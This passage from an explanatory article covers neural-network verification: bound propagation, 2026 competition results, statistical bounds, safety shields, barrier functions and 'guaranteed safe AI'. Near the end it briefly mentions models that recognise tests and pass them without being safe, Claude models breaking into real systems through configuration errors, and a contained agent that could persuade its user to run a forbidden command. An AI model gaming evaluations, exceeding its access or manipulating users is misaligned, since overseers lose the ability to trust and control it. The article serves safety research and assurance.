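equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore computes "x or y or z". A network can add up many such conditions, and the sum reaches the number of conditions only if a single choice of inputs satisfies them all. Further neurons compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends, so the query can exclude in-between values. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and nobody knows a method that can. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. The theorem describes the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier.

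### Why the bounds loosen

Fast verifiers use bound propagation, which avoids listing the on-off combinations. They calculate a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value, then use those ranges to calculate the next layer's. If the final range lies within the permitted outputs, the proof is complete. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron.

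Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first minus the second:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

Suppose a network's output is the difference between two neurons that always have the same value because they compute the same function of the input x. The output is always 0. If each neuron can range over [0, 1], interval arithmetic ignores their shared dependence on x and calculates an output range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. It therefore can't prove that the output stays below 0.6, although it does.

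If the input range is split in half, the same calculation gives an output between −0.5 and 0.5 on each half, which proves the property. Proving that the output stays below 0.01 would take more than 100 pieces, though. For a network with five inputs, cutting each into 100 pieces gives 10 billion combinations to check.

Better verifiers keep a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the output is x − x = 0. When x is between −1 and 1, the neuron's graph bends at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines, x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. The output then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is half as wide as the interval result but still too wide. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, the formulas are exact on each half, and it computes an output of 0 for both.

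α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes of such lines to tighten the bounds and then splits wherever they are still too loose. In a deep network, each layer's calculation starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the looseness accumulates, and in the worst case the number of splits doubles with every further neuron.

### What the 2026 competition verified

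In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 3,373 time-limited queries on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94%, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the test sets.

| Test set | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | A drone controller is stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
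| cersyve | A controller stays in a safe region | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Similar sentences get the same label | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice is sensible | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Metaroom | A tiny camera movement leaves the label unchanged | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | A small change to an image leaves the label unchanged | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
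| NN4Sys | Database and video software makes bounded errors | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |

The original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every NN4Sys property, including those of a network with 37 million parameters, but did not settle a fifth of the CIFAR-100 queries on networks a tenth of that size. A query that covers a small range of a few inputs can be easy even for a large network.

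People chose the queries with verifiers in mind, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. The team that contributed the vision transformers, for example, cut the number of layers and replaced one type of calculation with another. Many of the properties are also modest. The Metaroom properties cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate as the guarantee gets stronger. One image classifier, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the correct label would survive any such change for 66.0% of the images. For a classifier trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

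Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an unfinished tool whose output code corrupted its counterexamples. For most queries nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the organisers can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For this reason they included some test sets with known or hidden answers, and they want each tool eventually to output a proof that a separate program can check.

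Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat the network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and two machines can round differently. This makes no practical difference for a safety margin of 0.1, but when an output lies very close to the permitted limit, the network that runs on the robot may break a property that holds for the formula.

### Controllers that act repeatedly

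An ACAS Xu proof covers one piece of advice, but a robot makes thousands of decisions, and each changes the situation for the next. At each step, a verifier can calculate a region that contains every state the robot could have reached. This region is always slightly too big. If each step widens it by an unnecessary 5%, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second. By then it probably overlaps the failure set, and the proof fails even if the robot is safe.

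A safety certificate avoids the long calculation. It is a function B that gives every state a number, and the designer has to prove two things:

- No state with B ≥ 0 is in the failure set.
- From every state with B ≥ 0, the controller's next action leads to another state with B ≥ 0.

A robot that starts with B ≥ 0 then never fails, even though the verifier has checked only a single step. The cersyve queries require this kind of proof. They are harder than their size suggests because they cover the whole range of possible states instead of a small region around one example. The verifier must also treat the controller, the certificate and the equations of motion as one network.

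That limits the method to small problems for now. The cersyve systems have two to six state variables, while the policy for the simulated lunar robot takes in 261 numbers. On the drone queries, only α,β-CROWN and one other tool proved any of the 68 properties that held. To make these queries possible, the team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore shows that the controller is stable for the approximation, and someone still has to show that the drone behaves similarly enough.

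### Why a language model has no such formula

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, both defined mathematically. The requirement that a language model never cause harm provides neither. The inputs are all the texts that anyone might send. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts that are 1,000 tokens long, and no short formula picks out the ones that matter. Whether an output is harmful also depends on what happens after the model produces it. The same command to delete a folder is routine on a test machine and disastrous on a hospital's server.

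A developer could define "harmful" as "scored above zero by the cost model" and try to verify the network and the cost model together. Even if a verifier could handle billions of parameters, the proof would cover only harms that the cost model scores above zero.

The safeNLP queries are a small step in this direction. Researchers took sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask for medical advice, and generated rewordings with the same meaning. A separate language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the researchers reduced each list to 30 numbers. The verifier then tried to prove that a tiny classifier gives the same label everywhere in the smallest box that contains a sentence and its rewordings. It found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes. Some of these counterexamples may be points that no real sentence would produce, and a proof doesn't cover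 rewordings outside the box. The researchers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

### Generalisation bounds

When nobody can verify a network directly, a statistical result called a generalisation bound can give an upper limit on the trained policy's true failure rate, based on its performance on the training data. The simplest version assumes that the designer draws n scenarios at random from the conditions of use, and that training finds a policy that handles all of them without failing.

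A single bad policy, with a failure rate above ε, passes all n scenarios with probability at most e^(−εn). If training could have chosen any of N policies, the chance that at least one bad policy passes is at most N times that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

failure rate ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

With N = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is the 3/n rule for a policy tested on fresh scenarios. The term ln N accounts for choosing the policy with the same data used to test it. A network with k 32-bit parameters can take 2^(32k) forms, so ln N is about 22k. The next table assumes a million scenarios without a failure.

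| Policy | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed before the scenarios were drawn | 0.0003% |
| Trained on them, 1,000 parameters | 2.2% |
| Trained on them, 13,000 parameters | 29% |
| Trained on them, 1 million parameters | over 100% |

The bound in the last row is uninformative, since no failure rate can exceed 100%. More refined bounds use a measure of the trained network's complexity instead of the number of possible networks. If a program chosen in advance could compress the network to 10,000 bits, the bound would be 0.7%, whatever the network's original size. When a fresh test is possible, it is still far more informative for a safety case.

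The bound also assumes that the data represents the situations the final policy will meet. In reinforcement learning, data from early training doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the agent's actions determine which situations it meets, and those actions change as it learns. A designer can get around this in a simulator by fixing the starting conditions and random events of each scenario and replaying them with the final policy, but the result then applies only to the simulator.

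### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a network's predictions and guarantees how often the true value falls within it. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance. Engineers record 99 stops that the network didn't train on and rank them by how much further the car travelled than predicted. If the 95th-smallest excess is 1.2 metres, they add 1.2 metres to every future prediction.

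The next stop's excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the first 95 is at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any network, though a poor one needs a wider margin. It requires the new stop to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders of the 100 stops are equally likely. This condition fails if, for example, the 99 recorded stops were made on dry mornings and the new one is made on an icy morning.

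The 95% is also an average over all stops. If 5% of stops happen on ice, the margin can be too small for every one of them and the guarantee still holds, as long as the margin is large enough on dry roads. Rare disasters require far more data. A margin that fails at most once in a million stops requires at least 999,999 recorded stops, and with fewer the method can only justify an infinite margin. A car that brakes differently because of the margin also changes which situations it meets next, so recordings made beforehand may no longer be comparable.

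Two tools in the 2026 competition, one of them NNV, use conformal methods for networks that are too large for their exact methods. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's developers describe the conformal method as scaling better but giving only probabilistic guarantees.

### Putting a shield around the network

A designer can also check each action before the agent takes it, without proving anything about the network. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Software builds a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment, and the shield blocks or replaces any action that could break the rule. The safety proof doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the policy can be as large and opaque as the designer likes.

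Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, point out that Alshiekh and colleagues' method relies on a model without chance. When a lot is uncertain, a rule that forbids every possible collision may leave a car with no permitted action. They allow a small risk instead. Their shield first calculates, for each state and action, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision:

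P(s,a) = Σ over s′ of Pr(s′|s,a) · max over a′ of P(s′,a′)

Goal states have P = 1 and collisions have P = 0. The agent may take action a only if P(s,a) exceeds a threshold λ. The shield resembles a safety critic, but it calculates P from a stated model instead of learning it from failures.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb who has a 2% chance of stepping out in the next moment, and λ is 0.999. If the pedestrian stays put, the car passes safely.

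| Action | Learned value | Chance of avoiding a pedestrian who steps out | P(s,a) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 9 | 60% | 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.992 | no |
| Keep speed | 8 | 97% | 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.9994 | yes |
| Brake | 5 | 100% | 1 | yes |

The learned policy prefers to accelerate. The shield removes that option, so the car keeps its speed, the better of the two remaining actions.

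The 2% figure comes from the model. If the road runs past a school and the true figure is 5%, P for keeping speed is 0.9985 and the shield should forbid it. The shield still uses 2%, so it allows an action with 1.5 times the permitted risk, even though its arithmetic is correct. Bouton and colleagues say that the model must be conservative for the guarantee to hold on a real road.

The threshold also does not limit the total risk of a trip. P(s,a) assumes that the car takes the safest actions after the present one, but a trained agent always picks the permitted action with the highest estimated value. A car that meets ten such pedestrians on a trip and keeps its speed past all of them has about a 0.6% chance of a collision, six times what λ appears to allow. Bouton and colleagues state that the guarantee carries over to the trained policy, but their rule limits only the risk of each decision.

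#### Shield or penalty?

The shield was tested on a simulated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. The unshielded agent received a penalty for collisions. The shielded agent trained with a similar reward, and λ was 0.9999. Each figure covers 10,000 runs.

| Traffic | Collisions, penalty only | Collisions, shielded | Steps to goal, penalty only | Steps to goal, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
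| One pedestrian | 0.63% | 0.00% | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| One car | 0.20% | 0.00% | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| Both | 0.96% | 0.00% | 22.2 | 28.5 |

Tuning the penalty did not make it work as well as the shield. The researchers tried collision penalties from 1 to 5, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and at 5 the car stayed where it started. Even an agent that chose at random among the actions the shield permitted had no collisions, though it took more than 76 steps, so the safety came from the shield. The shield also worked throughout training, including before a penalty would have taken effect.

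The test conditions favoured the shield because the simulated pedestrians and drivers followed rules the researchers had written, and the researchers report no test with traffic that broke those rules. Also, 10,000 runs without a collision can't confirm a limit of one in 10,000, because they are consistent with a rate of up to about three in 10,000.

The other difficulty is the number of possible states. The researchers divided positions into 2-metre sections, which gave 204 states for their own car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. They avoided calculating all of these by building one shield against the car and another against the pedestrian, and permitting only actions that both allowed. The two shields can still conflict later, when the only way to avoid the pedestrian is to stop in front of the other car. In such cases their car braked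 hard, which they describe as always safe at this junction.

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter with a Lagrangian penalty on five Atari games. The filter replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It also excludes forbidden actions when calculating Q-values, so the agent doesn't count on rewards it can never collect. The filtered agent scored higher in all five games, by 7% (6,872 against 6,421 in Hero) to 59% (1,346 against 846 in BankHeist). These scores show that filtering need not hurt performance, but they don't show that it prevented more harm. In a separate test that replayed critical situations from one game, the filtered agent went a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the next-best method. Violations still occurred, and the rule for what is permitted came from outside the system.

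### Barrier functions

A shield that lists states can't cover a machine with many continuous variables. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead, a formula h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts an action only if h doesn't fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −κ·h

where κ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

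For a car approaching a stationary pedestrian at distance d with speed v and brakes that can slow it by b, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

At 15 metres and 10 metres per second, with b = 8, h is 15 − 6.25 = 8.75 metres. If the car accelerates at a rate a, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b). With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ b(h/v − 1), so a can be at most −1 here. If the learned policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the filter makes the car decelerate at 1 metre per second squared instead.

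The proof that the car never hits the pedestrian depends on b, the assumed braking deceleration. On ice, where b is actually 2, a collision is already unavoidable, but a filter that still uses b = 8 calculates a safety margin of 8.75 and brakes gently. Engineers can use the lowest plausible value of b, but this makes the car drive more slowly than necessary on dry roads.

Finding h is easy for one car and one pedestrian but hard for a walking robot, so researchers also train neural networks to represent it. A trained h may be wrong in some states, so the designer still has to verify a network. The certificates in the cersyve queries are trained networks of this type.

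### Learned wishes and a planner with hard limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving task between a learned network and a conventional planner that involves no learning. The network outputs what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each other car (give way to it, go ahead of it or keep away from it). The planner then searches the paths that meet its hard limits for the one that best fits these Desires.

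The Desires affect only the cost of a path. If another car is labelled "give way", for example, a path that reaches the crossing point at least half a second after that car has no added cost, and the added cost rises the earlier it arrives. The hard limits apply whatever Desires the network outputs. A path may not leave the road or come close to where another car will be at about the same time. Training therefore doesn't need an enormous accident penalty and avoids the noise that such a penalty causes.

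The planner has to predict where the other cars will be, so a path that meets every limit can still end in a collision if a driver brakes unexpectedly. In the researchers' experiment, each path covers only one second, but a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs two seconds to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. A collision-free path can therefore lead to an irrecoverable state unless the limits also require an escape route. The researchers tried the system on a busy merge using proprietary software. They call the result a demonstration and leave a reproducible comparison with other methods to future work.

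### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend these methods to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a **world model**, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states what must or must not happen in that model
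- a **verifier**, which provides assurance that the system meets the specification in the model

Bouton and colleagues' shield is a small example. Its world model is the set of traffic probabilities, its specification is "no collision before reaching the goal, with probability 0.9999", and its verifier is the repeated calculation of P(s,a).

One argument for this approach is that the alternatives are weak. Tests can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, and a model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe. Outsiders can also read and dispute a world model and a specification, which they can't do with a network's weights. Building verifiers may also be getting easier. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. In the 2026 competition, Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries, second only to α,β-CROWN, with no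 recorded errors. Users don't need to trust a verifier's author, human or AI, if the verifier outputs proofs that a small, trusted program can check.

Most objections concern the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say it can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. In a hospital or an economy, nobody knows how to list those effects. Caution also restricts what the system can do. If the model allows for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment, a car with good brakes can safely drive at about 9 metres per second when the nearest pedestrian is 5 metres ahead, but at only 4 when the distance is 1 metre, so it would hardly move on a crowded street.

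Designers could learn the world model from data, but then they need evidence that it is accurate in the situations that matter for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter when the system observes its surroundings, evaluates plans or carries them out, and they can persist through later updates. A planner can also end up choosing actions because the model misjudges them, as agents do with a safety critic.

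Another objection to guaranteed safe AI is that no verifier can be complete. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite formal verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every system that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This rules out a universal safety checker, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, or build systems simple enough to verify, so the objection is weaker than it first appears.

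A more modest version of the idea covers only what an AI agent can do to other software. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary through which an agent acts, such as the list of commands it may send, without assuming anything about the model behind it. The proof requires every external effect to pass through that boundary, so it doesn't cover operating system bugs, hardware faults or a network connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems through this kind of configuration error. The paper also describes how the proof can succeed while the running system goes unmonitored, because a safety condition that never applies is trivially true. The proof doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean, so an agent confined to a verified boundary could still persuade its user to run a forbidden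 command.
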